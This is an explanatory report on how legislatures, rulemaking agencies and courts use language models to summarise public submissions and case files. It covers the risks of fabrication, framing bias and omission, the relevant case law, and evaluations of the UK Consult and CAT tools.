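# AI summaries of evidence and public input in legislatures and courts

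## How legislatures and courts come to read through summaries

Legislatures, courts and government departments receive more text than their decision-makers can read, so members of parliament, ministers and judges have long relied on staff to read and condense it. In the past few years, some of these institutions have begun to give part of that work to language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write, classify or condense text on instruction. A model may sort the public's letters about a bill by whether they support or oppose it, draft a plain description of the bill, or reduce a long court file to a few pages for a judge.

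Decision-makers often read only the summary. An error in it then does as much harm as an error in the evidence, and the people who gave the evidence have no easy way to notice it.

### What arrives and who condenses it

The source record is the material that someone summarises. In a legislature it consists mostly of bills and submissions, which are anything that people or organisations send in answer to a call for views. Agencies that write regulations collect submissions too. In the United States, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule and takes comments from anyone before issuing the final rule. Courts work from filings, such as the complaint that opens a civil case and the motions in which each side asks the judge to do something. They also have exhibits (documents and objects offered as proof) and witness testimony, which can run to thousands of pages of transcript.

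| Source record | Who has usually condensed it | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to a committee | Committee clerks and staff, ministry officials, contractors | Committee members, then the whole chamber and the public |
| Comments on a proposed rule | Agency staff, contractors | The officials who settle the final rule |
| Bills | Research services, parliamentary libraries, members' own staff | Members, their staff, the public |
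| Court filings | Court clerks, law clerks, judicial assistants | Judges |
| Exhibits and testimony | The parties' lawyers, law clerks, judicial assistants | Judges |

A law clerk is a lawyer, often newly qualified, who reads the papers for a judge and writes a memorandum on them. The Judiciary of England and Wales's AI guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), covers clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff as well as judges. The Congressional Research Service writes summaries of bills for the US Congress, and FedScoop (2026) reports that it has a backlog.

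In New Zealand, staff of the Office of the Clerk first check that a submission is relevant to the bill and neither defamatory nor insulting, according to *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025), by the public broadcaster RNZ. The submission then goes to a select committee, a small group of members who consider the submissions and may change the bill before the final vote. How much of this material members must read themselves depends partly on the law and differs between institutions.

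Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher at the University of Waikato, told RNZ that human readers miss points through fatigue, boredom or a leaning towards particular views. The fair comparison for a machine summary is therefore what tired staff produce to a deadline, not a perfect reading of everything.

### The pressure of volume

The Treaty Principles Bill would have defined in statute the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding document. It drew more than 307,000 submissions (The Spinoff, *Select committee recommends scrapping Treaty principles bill amid huge opposition*, 2025). David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, said this was more than the previous two parliaments had received on all their bills combined. About 16,000 people asked to speak, and the committee heard 529 of them. Its 45-page report listed the themes that opponents and supporters had raised. Of the written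 submissions, 90% opposed the bill, 8% supported it and 2% stated no position (RNZ, 2025).

No member of the committee could have read all 307,000 submissions. At one minute each, they would take about 5,100 hours to read. Submissions closed on 14 January 2025 and the report came out on 4 April, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *A Treaty Principles Bill*, and those 80 days contain only 1,920 hours.

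Human staff might also have been able to do the reading. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, points out that staff processed more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill about conversion practices. He argues that they needed time and money, and he thinks the refusal of both is a large part of the present problem. The same arithmetic partly supports him, since thirty people could get through 307,000 one-minute readings in a little over four weeks. But a minute is not long for a serious submission, and even with more staff, members would still have to rely on somebody's summary.

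MPs in the House of Commons tabled an average of 296 written questions to ministers per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025, according to the Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). Nobody summarises these questions, but they show what happens to checking when volume doubles without an increase in staff hours. Clerks in the Table Office, who edit the questions and hold them to the House's rules, used to query 25% of them with the MP. In the current session they query 6%. Nick Beech, the office's acting deputy head, told MPs in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the rules had not changed and that the team had deliberately chosen to apply them differently. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) reports that the office also tried an automatic editing tool,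 which made less progress than a new search for duplicate questions, and that the clerks cut back the rules they applied instead of adopting the tool.

In American rulemaking the growth has been steeper and much less even. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments that agencies published on the government's main comment website. The average was about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals that attract mobilised responses account for most of the growth. An agency may receive a few dozen comments on each rule for years and then half a million on one, which makes staffing hard to plan.

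According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), US federal district courts took in 458,756 new matters in the year to June 2026, up 18.8% from the year before, while the number of judgeships stayed at 677, where it has been since at least 2021. The total for 2021 was higher, and AI is not the obvious cause of the latest rise. In TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026), petitions from immigration detainees challenging their detention grew fastest among the ten most common types of civil case, increasing more than eightyfold in a year.

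Two studies that leave such petitions out still find that a larger share of cases comes from people without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that these people brought about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. By the second quarter of 2025, their cases were also adding 158% more entries to each court's case logs in their first 180 days than the average before capable chatbots arrived. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94% of cases. Filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while total filings rose by only 2.9%. The extra load therefore comes mostly from the mix of cases rather than their total number, since judges have to read self-represented filings charitably and often at length.

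Both studies are descriptive, and neither proves that chatbots caused the change. Detecting AI drafting directly is also unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

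Institutions under this pressure have started to try language models as reading aids. House of Lords staff have built a trial tool for summarising written evidence to committees, Davies reports. The Congressional Research Service has tested models on its backlog of bill summaries. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* mentions a bill summariser that one congressman's staff built. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests that AI may help to summarise large bodies of text but warns against using it for legal research, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*.

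### How a language model produces a summary

A language model writes a summary one word or fragment of a word at a time. The software gives it the source text and an instruction, such as "summarise the objections in these submissions". The model then calculates how likely each word or fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

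Models learn these probabilities in training, first from a huge body of writing and then from examples and ratings of good answers, so their output reads like the work of a competent official. They usually stay close to the text they are given, but the basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the source record. Unless developers add such a check, a sentence's fluency is no evidence that anything in the record supports it.

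The submissions may also be too long for a model to process at once. For example, 300,000 submissions averaging 200 words would total 60 million words. If the model can process 500,000 words at a time, the software has to split the submissions into 120 batches, have the model summarise each one, and then have it summarise the 120 summaries. A point that only a few people made can be lost in either round.

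The same model can also sort submissions by choosing a label for each one from a fixed list in its instructions. When New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation consulted on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, the research firm Public Voice used a language model to give each submission a preliminary label for its stance: supporting, partially supporting, opposing or unclear. Theme mapping uses a longer list, in which each theme is a short label for a point that several submissions make, such as "cost to small shops". The model marks which themes each submission contains, and an ordinary program then counts the labels.

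Many projects both count views and summarize them. Nelson City Council used a tool to count the views for and against on each issue across 1,505 submissions and to write a summary of views. Staff developed the first draft of a report to councillors from that summary. Staff and councillors still read every submission.

A machine's sorting of submissions is much easier to check than its summaries of them. A person can label 200 of the same submissions without seeing the machine's labels, and anyone can then count how often the two agree. Summaries are harder to score because two capable people will summarize those 200 submissions differently, and neither version is the single correct one.

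But someone has to write the list first. A person who likes a bill's aim but objects to one clause might count as partially supporting or as opposing it, depending on how the instruction defines those terms. Fu warns that a slight change of wording can change a model's answers. A point that fits no theme on the list isn't counted, however many people make it.

### Fabrication, framing bias and silent omission

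In a hypothetical case, a committee receives 100 submissions on a bill to ban delivery vehicles from town centres before noon. Sixty shopkeepers object to the cost, and thirty-seven residents want cleaner air. Three disabled people point out that the ban, as drafted, also covers the minibuses that take them to morning clinics.

A summary of these submissions might contain a fabrication, which is a statement that the source record does not support. For example, it might say "The hauliers' association asked for a two-year delay" when no such association wrote in. It might also show framing bias, a slant that comes from how someone words, groups, orders or counts the points. Both halves of "Residents strongly welcomed cleaner air, although some businesses raised concerns about cost" are true, but a reader would guess that support outweighed opposition, when opponents outnumbered supporters sixty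 to thirty-seven. Finally, the summary might make a silent omission by leaving out the minibuses without indicating that anything is missing.

A committee member who doubts the sentence about the hauliers can search the submissions for the association's name and find within a minute that it isn't there. Checking the framing takes more work, but she can see the phrase "some businesses" and ask for the numbers. The point about the minibuses is harder to check because the summary omits it. She would have to know about it already or find it by reading the submissions, which the summary was supposed to spare her. Many products now link each sentence of a summary to its source, which helps her check the claim about the hauliers but doesn't show her that the minibuses were left out.

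Any summary has to leave things out. The Treaty Principles Bill report had one page for roughly every 6,800 submissions, so it had to omit nearly everything. Omission becomes a problem when readers can't tell that a relevant point is missing. A line such as "this summary leaves out points that fewer than five people made" at least lets them ask for the list. Points that few people made can also be useful. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, caution that large totals may hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule. In the invented case, three submissions out of a hundred had found the drafting mistake.

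### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers who test a machine's sorting usually report three numbers. Suppose that a person reads a submission and marks themes A, B and C, and that the machine marks only A and B. Precision is the share of the points reported that were correct. The machine reported two and both were right, so precision is 2/2, or 1. Recall is the share of the points that it should have found that it did find, here 2/3. The F1 score combines them:

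F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With these numbers it comes to (2 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3), which is 0.8.

F1 penalizes an imbalance between precision and recall more than a plain average would. If a machine has a list of thirty themes and marks all thirty on a submission that contains three of them, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. The plain average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

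F1 does not show whether the machine added themes or missed them. If the person marks A and B and the machine marks A, B and C, then precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8, the same as in the earlier example, where the machine dropped a theme instead of adding one. Low precision suggests fabrication and low recall suggests omission, so anyone worried about missing evidence needs to see recall separately. None of the three numbers measures framing. All three also treat the person's marks as correct, so a theme that both the person and the machine overlook does not lower the scores, and one that only the machine spots counts as an error.

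Scores pooled across themes can also be high when the machine misses one theme entirely. In the earlier example of a hundred submissions about delivery vehicles, each with one theme, the machine might correctly mark all sixty about cost and all thirty-seven about air but mark nothing on the three about minibuses. Over the whole set, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.97 and its F1 above 0.98, but its recall for the minibus theme would be zero.

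## Deciding what may be summarised and what must be read in full

Before a legislature or court uses a language model to summarise documents, someone has to decide which ones must still be read in full. Judges have ruled on similar questions for ninety years, because ministers and officials often sign decisions after reading only what their staff wrote. Nearly all of these rulings concern summaries written by people, but they are the closest thing to a legal standard for AI summaries.

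### What a decision maker may leave to staff

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his employees while the agents were absent. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such an order is invalid if an assistant considered the evidence and the Secretary did not. The statute required a "full hearing", and the Court wrote that "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the testimony in the Secretary's absence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, provided that the Secretary then weighed the evidence himself.

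The Court regarded rate-fixing as partly judicial work, so the Secretary could not treat anything as evidence unless it had been introduced as evidence, and could not exclude facts he ought to consider. He would break the first rule if he relied on a fabrication in a summary, and the second if the summary silently omitted such a fact.

Judges have given ministers more freedom to rely on summaries when making ordinary executive decisions. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986) concerned a grant of Aboriginal land in a uranium region of northern Australia. A mining company had written to the government to correct an official report on how the grant would affect the company, but the minister's briefing did not mention the correction, and the minister lost the case. Justice Brennan accepted that summarising papers is part of a department's job and that a minister who relies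 on the summary still makes the decision. But Chief Justice Gibbs held that if the summary leaves out a material fact that the minister has to consider, the minister has failed to consider it, even if he did not know about it.

The High Court of Australia returned to the question in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), and held that a minister may read only a summary if it is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". Joseph McQueen, an American facing removal from Australia, had sent 213 pages of letters, certificates and medical and prison papers to support his request to get his visa back. The minister read a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, and refused. Two lower courts held that he should have read McQueen's papers himself. One of them said that McQueen's answer about the risk of reoffending might leave a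 different impression when read in his own handwriting. The High Court agreed that it might, but considered this elaboration rather than essential content.

McQueen's lawyers had not identified any false statement or omission in the summary. The ruling therefore settles what a minister may do with a good summary, but not how he can tell whether a summary is good.

The High Court also repeated three limits from an earlier case. Reliance on a seriously deficient summary can suggest that the whole process was improper. A summary may be unsuitable if condensing an argument takes away its force. A minister whose staff tell him to look at a particular document must at least consider doing so. Parliament can go further and require him to read the papers personally. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 Federal Court of Australia case about protecting an Aboriginal site, Chief Justice Black thought that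 staff could sort representations into categories, group those in common form and summarise technical papers. He thought that "nothing short of personal reading" would do for some representations, but gave no test for identifying them.

### When a missing point undoes the decision

In 2020 the British transport secretary approved a new road and tunnel past Stonehenge, against the advice of the five inspectors who had examined the plan. The High Court in London quashed the approval in *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Limited) v Secretary of State* (2021) on two grounds. One was the failure to compare alternatives. The other was that the minister had to take account of the effect on every protected heritage asset, but his briefing did not adequately summarise those effects. A sufficient summary would have satisfied the court.

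Local Government Lawyer's *The Stonehenge Tunnel case* says that where the inspectors agreed with the road company about the effect on a site, they did not summarise it in their report, and nobody else briefed the minister on it. Estates Gazette's *R (Save Stonehenge World Heritage Site Ltd) v Secretary of State* adds that the large number of sites was no excuse, although nobody expected a minister to read every line of the environmental papers. This omission is easy to make because people who summarise a dispute tend to write about the points in dispute. A model told to "list the main points of disagreement" would leave out the same sites, and its summary would look complete.

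Leaving evidence out of a summary does not always make the resulting decision unlawful. In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005), a challenge to regulations on the herbal product kava-kava, the English Court of Appeal held that the minister's ignorance of certain research did not invalidate the regulations. The court was stricter about the government's evidence, which described the advice the minister received but did not include it. The parties accepted the description, but the court said it would have required the document itself, because a government could otherwise avoid disclosing advice by "tendering its own precis instead". An institution that uses a model to summarise evidence would be wise to keep the exact summary the decision maker read and the instructions used to produce it.

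Public consultations carry further duties. In *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court approved four requirements from a 1985 case. A public authority must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account. The council had asked residents how to share out a cut in council tax relief without telling them about alternatives to the cut, such as raising council tax or drawing on reserves, and the court declared the consultation unlawful.

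The case was decided on what the council had told residents, but it also shows how a summary could leave out something important. About 20 of the 1,287 responses (1.6%) mentioned other ways to cover the shortfall, and the Supreme Court took the low number as a sign that residents did not know what the options were. If the council had used a summary that listed only themes found in at least 2% of responses, or 26, councillors would have read nothing about the flaw that made their consultation unlawful.

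### The duty to answer comments in American rulemaking

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal rulemaking, American agencies must consider the comments on a proposed rule and address the significant ones. Broadly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that could change the rule. A single letter from an engineer may meet that test when 100,000 copies of a slogan do not, so an agency cannot tell from a count of themes which comments it has to answer.

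*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, quotes a warning from the federal appeals court in Washington that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. They admit that the limits of this principle are far from clear. They also expect trouble under the general ban on arbitrary decisions, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A model that misreads the comments could lead the agency into both errors. Agencies already have to explain and defend any mathematical model they rely on, and Ascher and Lewis argue by analogy that an agency would have to explain how it chose a language model, what instructions it gave and how it checked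 the output.

They also raise the problem of prejudgment. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is unalterably closed, though as far as they know no challenger has ever proved that an official's mind was. An opinionated official can still be persuaded by an objection, but a model instructed to rebut every comment may be unable to flag one that is right.

Ascher and Lewis mainly criticise a proposal by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. At that rate, half a million comments would get 83 minutes of review in total. Ascher and Lewis set aside lighter uses of AI, so their argument doesn't settle whether, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency may have AI sort comments under human supervision, as it plans to do. They cite no judgment against an agency over a language model's reading of comments.

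Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports two other risks that speakers raised at a panel. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said that courts look for a rational link between the evidence and the decision, and that nobody may know how an advanced system got from one to the other. This worry seems overstated where a model only summarises. Nobody can observe a staff member's reasoning either, and a court can still compare the agency's reasons with the comments. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights feared that officials might tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. That would be a much clearer breach, and easy to prove if the agency had kept the instruction.

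### Rulings on software that condenses a file

Canadian judges have come closest to ruling on machine-assisted case notes. In *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of his work permit, objecting that the decision relied on artificial intelligence through Chinook, software that immigration officers use to view applications. The Federal Court of Canada accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. The court would consider only whether the decision was reasonable, because "To hold otherwise would elevate process over substance."

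The case is a weak precedent for AI. The immigration department's own *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (IRCC, 2024) describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool that displays an applicant's information in one view and does not use AI. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked. The later rulings are still useful because an officer who works from a condensed view may miss what it leaves out, whether or not the software uses AI.

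*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews rulings in which applicants lost when they challenged Chinook itself and did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. The applicant in *Raja* (2023) lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. In *Safarian* (2023), the court set aside a refusal that consisted largely of stock phrases and did not make sense on the facts. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to a student's detailed study plan. Justice Grammond did not know whether Chinook was to blame, but wrote, as quoted by Prehar, that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

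An applicant would struggle to show what Chinook hid from the officer, because the department has not kept the spreadsheets the software produces. In *Mehrara* (2024) the court set aside another refusal because the reasons did not answer the evidence. It found no sufficient link to Chinook, but cautioned that systematically deleting what such tools generate may not be best practice. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the ruling entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the use of such technology.

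### Why legislatures have more freedom than courts

Courts rarely ask how members of a legislature informed themselves before a vote. Article 9 of the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which is also part of New Zealand law, stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and the US Constitution gives members of Congress a similar protection. A Haringey resident could sue over the council's consultation, but if she had written to a parliamentary committee instead, she would generally have had no legally enforceable right to have her letter read.

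The limits on legislatures are mostly political and procedural. Members can ask for the originals, submitters can complain in public, and a committee can call in the staff, as the House of Commons Procedure Committee did when it took evidence from the Table Office. But these checks work only if someone notices a problem, and members can't see an omission that a summary doesn't disclose. A legislature has more reason than a ministry to write its own rule about what somebody must read, because no judge is likely to impose one.

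In court, the parties have a right to put their evidence and arguments to the person who decides, and to answer what the other side says. The judge may have clerks read and draft but cannot delegate the judgment. A summary that describes one witness's account as "consistent" and another's as "confused" already contains part of that judgment, even if no one intended it to.

The stockyard agents in *Morgan* asked for a draft report they could object to before the Secretary decided, but the Supreme Court held that the law did not require one. When a model has summarised the evidence, a court could still let the parties see the summary and object to it before the court decides. They know the file better than anyone else, and each side has a strong motive to spot what is missing. This would suit a neutral digest of the record better than a memorandum advising the judge how to rule, which courts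 normally keep confidential.

### Whether a model is just another clerk

One argument is that none of this is new. At the panel that Government Executive covered, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. People also leave things out, as inspectors did in the Stonehenge report and officials did in the *Peko-Wallsend* briefing. Judges test a summary mainly by its content, and a ban on machine summaries would protect nobody if it let worse human ones through.

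A judge can ask a clerk whether anything in the medical records was odd, and the clerk may remember a page that seemed too minor to mention. When the *Morgan* case went back to the trial court, the Secretary and several of his assistants testified about how he had considered the case, according to the later opinion on OpenJurist. The Supreme Court then declared his order void in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). Everyday questioning in a judge's office matters more than this kind of questioning in open court, which is now rare because the Court said in 1941 that the Secretary should never have had to undergo it.

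A model can also answer questions, but its answer is newly generated text, not a record of why it left something out. One advantage over a clerk is that staff can rerun the model on the same file with a different instruction and compare the results, provided they have kept the file, the original instruction and access to the same version of the model.

The other difference is that one model can repeat the same error in every case. Suppose that 50 clerks each summarise 20 asylum files, and that each clerk has a 2% chance of habitually overlooking changes in an applicant's health. On average, one clerk has the habit and it affects 20 of the 1,000 files. Now suppose that one model summarises all 1,000 files and has the same 2% chance of having that habit. The average is still 20 files, but there is now a 98% chance that no files are affected and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are.

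A supervisor of 50 clerks may notice that one clerk's summaries never mention health, but a single model's summaries offer no such contrast. A second reading also helps less when the same model does it. If two clerks err independently, the chance that both omit health is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, whereas a second run of the same model will probably repeat the first run's mistake. An appeal court that used the model could repeat it again. But once somebody finds the fault, one correction may fix it for every later case. The danger is therefore greatest where decisions take effect before anyone has time to find the fault.

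Judges let ministers rely on summaries partly because they treat the knowledge and expertise of a department's civil servants as the minister's own, a principle that the High Court of Australia took from a 1980 English case. The minister in McQueen relied on officials who had marked where in the 213 pages he could find particular points. If a model writes the summary and no official reads the papers, it's hard to see whose knowledge the law could treat as the minister's, and none of the rulings above settles this.

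### A rule for sorting tasks

Someone planning to use a model can sort the work with four questions, in this order:

1. Does the exact wording decide the matter? If it does, the decision maker reads the passage itself and enough of the surrounding text to understand it.
2. Does a person have a right to be heard on a decision about them? If so, the decision maker reads that person's main statement in full, and a model may condense the attachments.
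3. Would a mistake cause serious harm? If it would, staff read every distinct original before anyone relies on the summary.
4. Would a mistake be hard to reverse? If so, staff read the originals here too, even if the harm in each case is modest.

If all four answers are no, the summary can stand alone, with the originals within reach and staff checking a sample.

| Task | What settles it | Who reads what |
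|---|---|---|
| Grouping identical letters about a bill | Low stakes, easy to redo | The model sorts and staff check a sample |
| Condensing general background reports for a committee | Low stakes, easy to correct | Members read the summary, with page references to the originals |
| Summarising comments on a proposed rule | Serious harm, slow to undo | Staff read each distinct comment, and the official reads the summary and the significant comments |
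| Deciding whether someone may stay in the country | Right to be heard | The decision maker reads the applicant's own statement, and a model may condense certificates and records |
| Interpreting a disputed contract clause or a witness's words | Exact wording | The judge reads the clause or the testimony |

This is stricter than the law in places. It would have required the minister in McQueen to read the handwritten statement, which the High Court did not. But the judges were reviewing a summary that nobody had faulted, and a minister who is still deciding cannot know whether someone will later find a fault in the summary. Reading a few more pages is a small burden compared with removing someone from the country by mistake.

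The time staff need to read every submission varies enormously. At a minute each, they would have needed about 21 hours for Haringey's 1,287 responses and about 5,100 hours for the submissions on the Treaty Principles Bill, minus any time saved by grouping identical submissions. A committee without the staff or time to read everything should at least publish how many submissions no person has read.

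## Summarising consultation responses and committee evidence

The UK government has built two tools that sort consultation responses by theme, and it has published test scores for both. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government, built Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both tools follow the routine that human analysts used: prepare the responses, draw up a list of themes, have policy staff approve it, mark the themes in each response, count the marks and write a report.

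### Preparing the responses

Staff first have to decide which responses to analyse together. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, and 48,345 of them (96%) came through four campaigns. Its staff used Consult on answers that followed the Commission's questionnaire. They added campaign answers to this group if the campaign had asked the same question, and reported the other campaign answers separately. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one at a time.

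Staff also choose how much of the text to change. Consult's developers change only the file format, according to *Consult*, the tool's official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), when the Australian government consulted on AI in high-risk settings, staff removed identifying details before using AI tools and let respondents opt out. People still read every submission. Removing personal details protects privacy but can also remove the reason to take a response seriously. For example, a respondent who writes "As the only midwife on the island" identifies herself but also explains why she would know.

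An answer such as "No, leave it alone" makes no sense without the question, so Consult adds background from the consultation document to each question before the model reads any answers. CAT's users supply similar context, including definitions of technical terms.

### Drawing up the list of themes

Without AI, analysts usually read a sample of responses and note the points they find. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions internal guidance that suggests reading 100 to 200 responses, and some analysts keep reading until they find no new points. Analysts know the policy and can recognise an important objection even when it is clumsily worded, but they may never see a point that only a few people made, whereas a language model can go through every response.

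Consult first has the model label each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The model then lists the topics in batches of responses that share a label, which should help the smaller side because its reasons go in separate batches. Finally, the software merges similar topics and rewords them as neutral themes. In DSIT's example, a consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce the themes "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". One neutral theme can cover people who disagree with each other, so a count for "freedom of choice" is hard to interpret unless it is split by stance.

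CAT runs the same responses through the model several times in different random orders and merges the results, because the attention a model gives a response can depend on the response's position in a long text. It also keeps a separate list of "golden insights", points that few people made but that could matter to the policy. Both teams tried older statistical methods that group similar texts. Consult's developers found the groups hard to understand and the methods poorly suited to responses that make several points. The Department for Transport got good results from one such method but expected to gain more from language models as they improved.

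*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identified topics in 4,322 submissions on a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act. The system had to support every topic with a word-for-word quotation, and it produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations. A reader can check any label against its quotations in seconds, but can't use them to find points that the system missed.

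The Department for Transport tested how complete CAT's lists of themes were in a blind evaluation, in which people and CAT worked without seeing each other's answers. Researchers and paid online workers had already identified 165 themes across 11 questions. CAT found 124 of them, a recall of 75%, ranging from 57% to 85% on individual questions. Only half of CAT's themes matched one on the human lists. The rest may include both real points that people overlooked and fabrications, but the Department can't say how many of each, because it used another language model to do the matching. Since CAT missed a quarter of the themes people found, its lists need review before use.

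### Getting the list approved

Both tools stop at this stage so that people can read and change the list of themes, because any theme missing from the approved list will be missing from every later count. The tools differ in what they show these reviewers.

Consult's first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that policy staff read a short list of themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and example responses for each theme. The staff saw three examples per theme at first, and ten after they asked for more. They proposed changes over several rounds, such as splitting a theme about all the characteristics that equality law protects into one theme for each, and an engineer revised the list each time.

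The staff liked the first draft but found the work exhausting. Each round was as hard as the last, and because nobody could edit the list after approval, the staff felt it had to be perfect. When reviewers later checked the labels on individual responses, they marked 14% of the responses as containing a point that the list didn't cover. On a second look, they found that most of these points had been on the machine's longer list, but merging and editing had removed them.

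CAT's reviewers read a random sample of responses alongside the list, which takes from 45 minutes to five hours per 100 responses. This is slower than reading examples that a machine has picked to illustrate themes it already found, but a random sample may contain a point that the machine missed. The later section on omissions covers how many responses people need to read to find such points.

In live use, CAT's recall was 90%: its first draft had included 90% of the themes on the final lists for 32 questions. In two of the four consultations recall was 100%, so the reviewers had added no themes. That score could mean that the drafts were complete, or that reviewers given a tidy and plausible list stopped looking for missing themes.

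Makinson and colleagues suggest mapping a small sample of responses before anyone approves the list of themes. This seems worth the extra day or so, because a few badly defined themes cause many of the labelling errors. On one Scottish question with ten themes, reviewers removed 148 of Consult's labels, 84 of them for a single theme that a trial run would probably have shown to be a problem.

### Mapping themes to responses

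Once the list of themes is approved, the model rereads each response and marks the themes in it. Consult also records a reason for each choice. CAT runs the model several times and keeps a theme only if a majority of runs chose it, which removes one-off mistakes but not those that most runs make. The wording of the instructions also affects the results, as the section on framing shows with New Zealand's stance labels.

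Designers can also give the model a label for points that the list doesn't cover. In the Scottish trial, Consult had one called "Other" and used it 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given". Consult had recorded that these people gave no reason when they had given one that wasn't on the list, and a reader couldn't have seen this from the final counts.

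The Department for Transport tried to flag doubtful labels for a person to check, using the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes each answer. These probabilities were close to 100% for every label that the team tested, including ones that reviewers rejected, so the Department dropped the idea.

Mapping every response by hand is slow and expensive. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which it puts at £80,000 to £100,000.

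### Counting and writing up

Errors in labelling individual responses matter less if they cancel out in the totals, but often they don't. On the Scottish question with ten themes, Consult's most common theme had 318 responses and the next had 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the first had 250 and the second had 329, so they swapped places. A minister who read only the most common concern would have read the wrong one, although the top three themes were the same before and after the corrections.

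Makinson and colleagues argue that rankings matter more to policy than exact counts, and most themes in the Scottish trial moved by less than one place on average. Their argument is reasonable for common themes. But when the Incubator for AI later ran the same check on a consultation about disability benefits, it excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. Such a check would have left out the few Haringey residents who mentioned alternatives to the council's planned cut.

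CAT gives each percentage a margin of error, which shows how much the figure might vary with a different sample of similar responses. The margin doesn't cover labelling mistakes. If CAT marked a theme in 30% of 10,000 responses, the range would be about 29% to 31%. But if it had missed one in five of the responses that contain the theme, and had made no other mistakes, the true figure would be 37.5%.

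The Department's guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", because people choose whether to respond and coders make mistakes. Vague phrases avoid false precision, but they also give the writer more room to slant the account. Printing the counts next to these phrases would let readers judge whether the wording is fair.

Readers also need to know what each percentage is a share of. The Independent Water Commission asked people to choose their top priority for the water system and reported that 19% of responses mentioned nationalisation. That was a share of the 361 people who chose "other" and explained why, so it represents about 69 people, or roughly 4% of the 1,616 who answered the question. The commission's report gives all these numbers, but a summary of it could easily leave them out.

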